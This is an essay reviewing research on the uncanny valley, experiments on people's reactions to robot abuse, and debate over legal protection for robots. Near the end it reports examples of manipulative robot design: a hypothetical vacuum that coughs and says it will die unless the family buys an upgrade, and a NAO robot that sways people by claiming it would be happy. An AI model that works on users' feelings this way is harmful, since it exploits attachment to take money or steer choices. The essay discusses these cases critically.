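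In a larger follow-up, *Uncanny but not confusing*, Mathur, Reichling and colleagues assembled 122 robot and 60 human faces, all seen from the front with neutral expressions. At six colleges and universities in four countries, 358 people rated each face from −100 (extremely mechanical) to +100 (extremely human-like). In a separate session, they rated how friendly and pleasant, or how creepy, it would be to deal with the face's owner in a setting such as a museum information desk. The sessions were about a week apart, which made one rating less likely to influence the other.

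The fitted curve had all three parts. Likeability rose to −18.0 at a human-likeness of −80.9, fell to −67.4 at −23.6, and then climbed to 59.6 at 93.2, where faces were almost indistinguishable from human ones. This is the best evidence that the valley exists, but the curve differs somewhat from Mori's. The low point is only 38 per cent of the way from mechanical to human, so people most disliked faces they saw as mostly mechanical and responded well to nearly human ones. The first hill is also small. It is confined to the most mechanical tenth of the scale, and likeability is below zero even at its peak. Mathur and colleagues take this to mean that following Mori's advice to stop at the first peak could limit a robot's social success.

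Mara, Appel and Gnambs, in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, give a reason to doubt that last inference. They pooled 131 evaluations of robots on the Godspeed scales, from 49 studies with 3,556 participants, and found a median likeability of 3.92 out of 5. A third of the evaluations were of NAO, which has a plainly robotic face. People in these studies mostly judged whole robots, many of them moving, while Mathur's raters judged still images of robot faces mixed in with human ones. A mechanical face may look worse when seen among human faces.

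Mara and colleagues found that likeability rose with anthropomorphism, then levelled off about three quarters of the way up the anthropomorphism scale. They could not test whether likeability falls beyond that point, because hardly any robot had an average anthropomorphism score above 3.5. Anthropomorphism explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in likeability between samples, so designers have many other ways to make a robot likeable. Mori had predicted that movement would change the shape of the curve. Mara and colleagues found no such change, but only 19 of the results came from robots that kept still.

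Diel and colleagues covered a wider range of stimuli, including computer-animated characters and altered photographs. Across 247 effects from 72 studies, the average Hedges' g was 1.01. Hedges' g is the difference between two average ratings in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large. But small studies tended to report bigger effects, a common sign that studies with unsuccessful results went unpublished. Without the 66 least precise effects, the average fell to 0.68, which is still substantial.

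An average effect of this kind doesn't establish the N shape, since a study could add to it just by showing that people prefer humans to androids. Where possible, Diel and colleagues estimated the effect for each side of the valley separately. It was 1.34 for the climb from the bottom to the human peak, but only 0.64 for the fall from the first peak. The fall is the surprising part of Mori's claim, and the evidence for it is weaker. The evidence most relevant to robotics is also limited. Only three studies compared existing robots or characters using standardised pictures, and their combined effect of 0.82 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.77).

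### Why would a robot seem eerie?

The idea that people dislike what they can't classify explains the valley in real robot faces poorly. The German psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch suggested something like it in 1906, and on this view an android is unpleasant because the mind keeps switching between "human" and "robot". Mathur and colleagues tested the idea by having people sort the same 182 faces into those two categories as fast as they could while software tracked the mouse, because a hesitant person's cursor wavers between the two buttons. People were evenly split at a human-likeness of 42.5, far from the bottom of the valley at −23.6. They almost always called the most disliked faces robots, and did not on average dislike the most ambiguous ones. Confusion accounted for at most about 8 per cent of the link between human-likeness and likeability on the main measures, and none of these estimates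 differed reliably from zero.

A rival account attributes the eeriness to mismatched features, such as glassy, mechanical eyes in an otherwise lifelike face. If two faces are equally human-like overall, only the one with inconsistent features should look eerie. This would also explain Mori's own examples of the cold handshake and the slow smile. A 2015 review by Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, found inconsistent evidence for the valley in general but support for perceptual mismatch. MacDorman, who co-translated Mori's essay and has long favoured this account, cites his own 2016 experiment with Chattopadhyay, in which making features less consistent in realism strengthened the effect and making the category less certain did not.

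MacDorman argues that mismatches are worse in something that looks human because people become experts on faces and bodies from infancy. They learn to notice small differences, such as how far apart the eyes are, so there are more ways for a humanlike robot to look wrong. Human-looking things also provoke stronger social feelings, including empathy and a sense of threat. However, the effect also occurs with animals. Diel and colleagues found four studies that used pictures of animals, and the 18 effects in those studies averaged 1.94. This fits an explanation based on things looking wrong better than one that depends on the line between human and machine.

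The third explanation is that the unease depends on whether people attribute a mind to the robot. Wang, Cheong and colleagues distinguish two versions of it in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*. In one, people are disturbed because they attribute a mind to a machine. In the other, they are disturbed because they first take the android for a person and then stop attributing a mind to it. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner supported a version of the first in 2012, proposing that both a machine with feelings and a human without them are unnerving. Their materials included a written description of a supercomputer, so this kind of unease doesn't require a human face.

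MacDorman now thinks the effect originates in perception and that attributing a mind to the robot may intensify it. He cites a finding that people who saw a human-like robot for a twentieth of a second found it about as eerie as people who saw it for three seconds. This suggests that people need only a brief look to find a robot eerie. It is weaker evidence against the idea that eeriness comes from attributing a mind, because people who see a robot briefly can still think about it before answering, and they may attribute minds very quickly.

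Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, try to combine category ambiguity and mismatch in one mathematical model. An observer has an idea of what a typical robot looks like and what a typical human looks like, and how much each varies. The observer then sees something with human-likeness y. If y would be unusual for a robot, it is surprising under the category "robot", and likewise for "human". Affinity is low when surprise is high:

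A(y) = P(robot | y) × ln p(y | robot) + P(human | y) × ln p(y | human)

Here p(y | robot) is how probable appearance y is for a robot, and P(robot | y) is how strongly an observer who has seen y believes the thing is a robot. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so improbable appearances lower affinity.

For illustration, Honda and colleagues put the typical robot at 0 and the typical human at 10 on a scale of human likeness, and let robots vary much more than humans. Putting their values into the formula gives an affinity of −2.16 at 0, −3.84 at 6 and −1.51 at 10. Affinity dips into a valley at 6 because something with that degree of likeness fits neither category well. In a second version of the model, the observer judges appearance and motion separately, and affinity also falls with the square of the difference between them. A human face with robotic movements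 therefore has low affinity even if its average likeness is unremarkable.

The first version fits Mathur's data poorly because it puts the valley almost exactly at the point where the observer is undecided between robot and human. In Mathur's data, those two points were far apart. The mismatch version might fit better, but Honda and colleagues explored it only in simulations.

Honda and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty in an experiment with 33 adults. Participants looked at a robot's face, sharp or blurred, and then rated the familiarity of a computer-made blend of robot and human, also sharp or blurred. Familiarity dipped for blends in the middle of the range, and blurring the blend made the dip shallower, as the model predicts. But blends often contain artefacts, such as half-transparent features that no real robot would have, and blurring may have hidden them. Seeing the robot's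 face sharp rather than blurred raised the blend's familiarity slightly (p = 0.034). The model predicts an increase for robot-like faces and a decrease for intermediate ones, but there was no reliable evidence that the effect depended on how human the blend looked. Honda and colleagues count three of their four hypotheses as supported, though one of the three predicted an increase for robot-like faces in particular and they found only a general increase. They also measured familiarity, which is the most doubtful translation of *shinwakan*.

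Mismatch has the best support of the three explanations. Mathur and colleagues recommend testing whether inconsistent features predict dislike among real robot faces that are equally human-like overall, and the mismatch explanation has yet to pass that test.

### Does eeriness reduce moral concern?

People might avoid an eerie robot and still object when someone kicks it. Yang, Li and colleagues (*Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, 2025) recruited 201 people online and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long, of a person abusing a robot. Software tracked their facial expressions through a webcam. Afterwards they rated their own emotions and how human the robot seemed, and used Ho and MacDorman's scales to rate how uncanny it seemed.

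| Robot | Abuse in the video | Humanness | Anger | Guilt | Facial anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged "spider" | Legs broken off one by one | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged robot | Kicked and pushed over repeatedly | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Struck, shoved and taunted | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Yang and colleagues' figures don't support the "clear uncanny valley" they report, with the two-legged robot at the bottom. People did find the two-legged robot eerier than the spider, by 0.69 points, but the gap of 0.39 between it and the humanoid was not reliable (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.85). The two-legged robot and the humanoid also did not differ reliably in humanness, so there is little basis for placing one further along Mori's horizontal axis than the other. Neither was nearly human, as all three robots had average humanness scores below 3.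 Three robots are also too few to show affinity rising, falling and recovering.

The two-legged robot did score higher than both others on a second measure, spine-tingling, by 0.92 points over the spider and 0.67 over the humanoid. But participants gave these ratings just after watching the abuse, and Ho and MacDorman's word pairs include boring/shocking and unemotional/hair-raising, so they may have been describing the repeated kicking rather than the robot. It is also unclear what the third group saw, because the paper calls that group's robot "fully humanoid" in the methods and "animal-like, four-legged" in the results.

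The difference in anger is more convincing. People reported over a point more anger for both the two-legged robot and the humanoid than for the spider, and their comments fit this pattern. Some who watched the spider called their sympathy irrational, while one person who watched the two-legged robot imagined a small child being bullied. Since each robot was treated differently, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap is due to the robot's form. The spider was arguably treated the most destructively, which would make the low anger on its behalf more striking, but taunts and kicks look more like bullying between people and may provoke anger for that reason. The results for guilt are weaker. Yang and colleagues describe guilt as significantly higher for both of the other robots than for the spider, but their comparison of the humanoid with the spider doesn't reach the usual threshold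 for significance.

People were at least as angry about the abuse of the robot rated most uncanny as about the abuse of the humanoid, so there is no evidence here that eeriness makes people care less. A better test would compare people who watched the same video, to see whether those who found the robot eerier were less angry. The robot and the abuse would then be the same for everyone.

Yang and colleagues go further and propose that uncanniness increases protective feelings. They rely mainly on the facial recordings, in which viewers showed significantly more flashes of anger in response to the two-legged robot than to either of the others. These flashes were rare, averaging 0.16 per person across the whole study (standard deviation 0.89), so a few expressive viewers could have produced most of the difference. Viewers reported being about as angry on behalf of the humanoid as on behalf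 of the two-legged robot.

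## Should our feelings for robots shape the law?

If enough people get angry when someone kicks a robot, lawmakers may have to decide whether to respond. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, asked whether some robots should get limited protection modelled on animal cruelty laws. She presented the paper at the We Robot conference, and it was published in a book in 2016. She made a prediction about what people will demand and a separate argument about how mistreating robots affects people, and either could be right without the other. She did not claim that robots feel anything.

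### Darling's case for protection

The prediction is based on how people already treat lifelike machines. A US colonel called off the test of a six-legged mine-clearing robot because he couldn't stand watching it drag itself along on its last leg. Owners of Aibo robot dogs put them out of the room before undressing. Darling thinks people's concern for animals works much the same way and has shaped the law. US bans on slaughtering horses for meat reflect a widespread feeling that eating horses is offensive, not any biological difference between horses and cows. Few people wanted to save the whales until they heard recordings of whale song. If attachment decides which animals get protection, people who grow attached to robots may want laws to protect them too.

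The other part of Darling's case is the indirect argument that people should treat robots well because of what mistreating them does to people. It comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that a man who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with other people. Her everyday example is a toddler kicking a robotic pet. Parents step in partly because the toy is expensive, but also because the child might go on to kick a cat or another child. She suggests that even adults who know how a robot works may not fully separate "alive" from "lifelike" in their subconscious.

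Darling's working definition of a social robot is a physical object that acts with some autonomy and was designed specifically to interact socially with people. She admitted that this might be too broad, and that it leaves out robots people care about even though they weren't designed for social interaction, such as the mine-clearer. It would probably also exclude the Hexbug from her later experiment. A law protecting social robots would also have to define mistreatment. It would cost money to enforce, limit what owners can do with their property and perhaps discourage investment in research. She called the question of whether to pass one "by no means simple".

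### Does attachment justify a law?

Even if Darling is right about why people protect animals, it doesn't follow that they should protect robots. Whale song made people care about whales, but the whales' suffering was a reason to protect them even before people noticed it. That reason doesn't apply to a robot that feels nothing. The unequal treatment of horses and cows is also a poor precedent, because one could just as well conclude that cows deserve more protection. Darling anticipated the objection about suffering, and offered the indirect argument partly for readers who would limit protection to things that can suffer.

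She may also underrate the role of suffering in animal law. Flattery notes in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* that animal protection laws usually rest on the view that animals are sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain, and cites the US Animal Welfare Act of 1966 and its British counterpart of 2006. Popular feeling may explain why these laws protect some animals better than others without justifying the laws themselves.

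People's distress could still justify a narrower law. *Improving the acceptability of social robots* compares robot abuse to workplace bullying, which is linked to stress and depression in people who witness it. The comparison is weak, because someone who sees a colleague bullied knows that a person is being hurt and may fear being next. But if watching robot abuse does harm bystanders, that is a reason to restrict it in public and not in private homes. According to Flattery, the legal scholar Kamil Mamak takes roughly this position, objecting to public violence against robots but opposing a ban on private violence.

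### Are people asking for protection?

So far the law has not moved in the direction Darling predicted. No jurisdiction appears to protect robots from cruelty as such. Someone who smashes a neighbour's robot can be liable for property damage, as with a car, but owners can generally destroy their own. Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid made by Hanson Robotics, in 2017, and Japan has given a chatbot official residency, but these look more like publicity than legal protection. YouTube once took down videos of fighting robots under its animal cruelty rules, but Darling reports that this was a mistake and that the site restored them when their creators complained.

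Some people would support rules or laws protecting robots. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 201 people whether society should have them. This was apparently the same experiment that used the abuse videos of the spider, two-legged and humanoid robots, since the sample size and humanness ratings match. The researchers scored each person by subtracting the weight they gave to loyalty, authority and purity from the weight they gave to care and fairness, then split the sample at the median into more and less progressive groups.

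| Moral outlook | Robot in the video | People | Views on legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less progressive | Spider | 33 | Opposed, because robots are property |
| More progressive | Spider | 37 | Opposed, because property law is enough |
| Less progressive | Two-legged or humanoid | 68 | About 40% for some protection, 60% against |
| More progressive | Two-legged or humanoid | 63 | Often conditional, for example on robots becoming sentient |

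The 40 per cent is about 27 people, so the margin of error is around 12 points either way. The figure probably overstates everyday support, because participants had just watched someone abuse a robot and answered a question about how they would feel if the victim were an animal. "Less progressive" means only that a person scored in the lower half of this sample. Still, this is more support than Darling found at her Geneva workshop.

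Opposition was much more uniform among people who had seen the spider. This fits Darling's view that protection would depend on which robots people happen to relate to. In *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, the philosopher Selinger (2021) asked her whether legal protection would depend on the arbitrary triggers that make some robots cute and others annoying. Darling said it would, as it has for animals, but that she wasn't calling this the best path.

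### The indirect argument

Flattery gives the most careful version of the indirect argument. If people regularly mistreat robots that look and act sentient, they become more likely to mistreat humans. People ought to avoid anything that has this effect, so they ought to avoid mistreating these robots. The conclusion is about how to behave, but Flattery also treats it as a reason for legal protection.

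Most of the dispute is about the first premise, which is empirical. Flattery suggests it might be true because signs of pain trigger moral reactions, such as pity, more or less automatically. Someone who keeps overriding those reactions may weaken them, and they help stop people from hurting one another.

Critics such as David Levy object that animals suffer and robots don't. But as Flattery points out, Kant's argument doesn't rest on the animal's suffering either. In Kant's view, a man who shoots his dog when it can no longer work doesn't wrong anyone, but he damages his own humanity. Mark Coeckelbergh and others complain that the argument protects robots only for our sake. That is true, but it is hardly a fault, since the argument starts from the premise that robots have no interests to protect.

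Paula Sweeney's objection is better. People who kick dogs believe that the dogs feel pain, but people who kick robots don't believe this of robots, so the two acts may involve different habits. Flattery answers that moral reactions aren't very sensitive to such beliefs. He points to the Pleo workshop, the Hexbug study and the public anger over a 2015 video in which Boston Dynamics employees kicked Spot, a robot dog that nobody thought could suffer. The University of Melbourne's *Abusing a robot won't hurt it* makes the similar point that people pity characters in books without believing that they exist.

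These examples show that people can react to a robot they know to be unfeeling, but not that overriding the reaction weakens it or that any change carries over to people. Surgeons get used to cutting into bodies, and this doesn't obviously make them more willing to hurt anyone. They know why they are cutting, and a person hitting a robot may likewise keep in mind that it is a machine. Fiction also supports the sceptics to some extent, because people often read about murders without apparently becoming more tolerant of real ones.

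Darling's example of the toddler is more plausible, since small children often can't say whether a robot feels pain. But it does little to support a law, because a parent can already tell a child to stop kicking the robot. Darling acknowledges that this is easy when the parent controls both the child and the robot. She replies that a general rule would set a standard for society and spare children from seeing others "torture" a toy they love.

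Another version of the argument doesn't rely on a causal claim. In an interview quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), Christoph Bartneck says that a robot is a representation of humans, so treating it badly "reflects also poorly on us". Several of Yang and colleagues' participants reasoned similarly, including one who asked whether a person who bullies a machine would also bully a child. This may well be right as a judgment of character, but it is a weak basis for a criminal offence because legal systems mostly leave people free to be unpleasant when nobody gets hurt.

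Even if the first premise is true, a law doesn't automatically follow. Flattery considers the worry that the same reasoning would justify banning having several drinks or working in a stressful job such as policing, since both may make people treat others worse. He replies that the argument concerns only the most lifelike robots and that deciding how much morality to legislate is difficult in general. That doesn't really answer the objection. Lawmakers would need to know how much harm robot abuse causes before they could weigh it against the drawbacks of a ban, and nobody can yet estimate that harm even roughly.

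### Does cruelty to robots spread to people?

Flattery knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans, and Darling told Selinger in 2021 that "we just don't have the empirical answers yet". Darling's Hexbug experiment found a link between empathic concern and hesitation, which suggests only that character affects how people treat robots, whereas the indirect argument requires that how people treat robots affects their character. In BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, Darling says that the link with empathy doesn't answer whether beating up robots makes people more violent.

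Advocates therefore rely heavily on research about animals, which Darling describes cautiously. She says that nineteenth-century campaigners had no evidence for their claim that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people, and that the idea caught on partly through prejudice against the lower classes. There is now good evidence that the two kinds of cruelty often occur together, and many US states have reporting laws that allow a case of animal abuse to trigger a child abuse investigation. But violence towards animals could be a warning sign of a violent person without being a cause, and Darling says the research is mixed on whether children who abuse animals become more violent.

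Flattery accepts that an underlying trait, such as a lack of empathy, probably explains some of these cases. He suggests that continued abuse could make the trait worse, which is plausible but is another causal claim that needs evidence. Even firm proof that hurting animals makes people crueller wouldn't show that abusing robots does the same. Someone who tortures a cat gets used to causing real pain, and Sweeney objects that this may be what makes them crueller.

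Video games are the other common comparison. The American Psychological Association reported in a 2020 resolution that violent games are associated with more aggression and less empathy, but other studies conflict with this, and nobody has conclusively linked the games to real-world violence. Darling said in the BBC Science Focus article that people often seem to keep games separate from the rest of life without trouble. Flattery thinks animals are the better comparison because robots, like animals, are physically present.

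Studies of robots and other artificial agents come closer to the question, but they don't answer it either:

- *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality (2018)* cites studies in which abuse made up between 10 and over 40 per cent of what people said to artificial agents. The association in its title is what one would expect if robot abuse made people antisocial, but also if antisocial people simply abuse robots more.
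- *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes earlier experiments with the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. People who had dealt with an unfair algorithm were later less willing to punish an unfair human. This suggests that dealings with machines can carry over to people. But the participants were on the receiving end of the bad treatment, and the experiments had no fair or neutral algorithm for comparison.

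The effect could go the other way. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* contrasts "practice", where insulting a chatbot makes a person more likely to insult people, with "relief", where venting at the chatbot makes them less likely to. According to the paper, most of the evidence so far favours practice. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* describes the effect on real-life interactions as unclear, which seems the safer reading for robots. If relief turned out to be common, a ban on abusing robots could do harm.

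Darling changed her position in response to this uncertainty. In her 2021 book *The New Breed*, she says that intuition no longer satisfies her and that she wants rules based on evidence of whether robots change people's behaviour. If abusing lifelike robots proved harmful, she thinks regulation similar to animal abuse law might follow. But she doubts that research will ever fully resolve the question, and still expects that lawmakers may go by emotion regardless of the findings.

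### Duties for the people who make robots

Some critics think the debate focuses on protecting the wrong party. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2021), in *Debunking Robot Rights*, argue that machines are not the kind of thing one can grant or deny rights to. They would rather limit machines, because existing systems harm marginalised people. They see corporate rights as the closest legal parallel, and say these have undermined US elections and the rights of workers and consumers. They also warn that robot rights could help companies escape responsibility, and that talk of autonomous machines hides the human labour and environmental harm behind them.

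Advocates can answer part of this. Flattery uses "rights" broadly, for any protection that a society gives, and a rule against smashing robots needn't make them legal persons, just as a rule against demolishing a historic building doesn't make the building one. Darling doesn't want robots to take the blame for anything, and told Selinger that holding a runaway robot responsible would be as absurd as blaming a tiger that a careless zookeeper let escape. Some people also object that empathy for robots uses up concern that humans need. Darling replies that empathy isn't a fixed quantity, and cites a 2019 study by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino in which supporters of animal rights were also more likely to favour help for the poor. That is only a correlation, and animals can suffer, but it counts against the idea that caring about one group must mean caring less about another.

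The point about corporate power is harder to answer. Marty, a six-foot robot with googly eyes, looks for spills in Stop & Shop supermarkets. Darling says shoppers hate it because it gets in their way and seems to watch them. If a cruelty law covered Marty, a customer who shoved it could face a penalty on top of paying for any damage, and the law would mainly benefit the company that put the robot there.

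Flattery adds an objection based on the indirect argument's own purpose, which is to protect humans. If lifelike robots put people's moral habits at risk, building fewer of them would be more effective than passing laws on how to treat them. He concludes that the argument's advocates should accept a principle of minimising the appearance of sentience in robots. Other reasons can outweigh this principle, for instance if a robot could provide important health care only by seeming to have feelings. The principle puts the first duty on designers, and nothing similar applies to animals because people did not invent them.

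Darling (2015), in *Who's Johnny?*, published as a book chapter in 2017, had already proposed a milder way to control attachment, which is to use names and stories to encourage people to anthropomorphise some robots and not others. Bonding can help with companionship, teaching and therapy, but it can be dangerous if a soldier hesitates to send in a bomb-disposal robot. Changing how people talk about a robot is cheaper than redesigning how it moves, and it doesn't restrict anyone's property rights. But it may not be enough, since her 2012 paper describes soldiers who named their robots and gave them medals without any encouragement from the designers.

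Companies can also exploit customers' attachment to robots. Selinger describes an example from the privacy scholar Woody Hartzog, in which a family's cute robot vacuum cleaner coughs and says that it will die unless they buy a software upgrade. Darling called this concern urgent and wanted consumer protection law to deal with it before such robots become convincing. Unlike the indirect argument, this concern doesn't depend on an unproven effect on character, because the customer loses money directly.

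Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, sort designs by what a machine claims about itself. At level 0 it makes no claim to be humanlike. At level 1 it has humanlike features but reminds users that it is a machine. At level 2 it talks as if it had goals of its own and doesn't correct anyone who believes this, and at level 3 it claims feelings or a lasting self. They cite an experiment in which a NAO robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot was more persuasive when it said it would be happy if people used its guess than when it cited its computer vision system. They place the appeal to its happiness close to level 3.

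Babel and colleagues would make level 1 the standard for most uses and reserve level 3 for rare emergencies, such as talking someone out of suicide. They think level 3 designs may already break the European Union's AI Act. The relevant rules protect users rather than robots. Article 5 bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour, and Article 50 requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with an AI.

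Reminders that a robot is a machine help people who would otherwise be fooled, but they may do little about the reactions that concern Darling and Flattery. Flattery makes this criticism of an earlier proposal to make it obvious that robots are machines. People may still feel sorry for a robot that whimpers, even when they can see its circuits and know exactly what it is.
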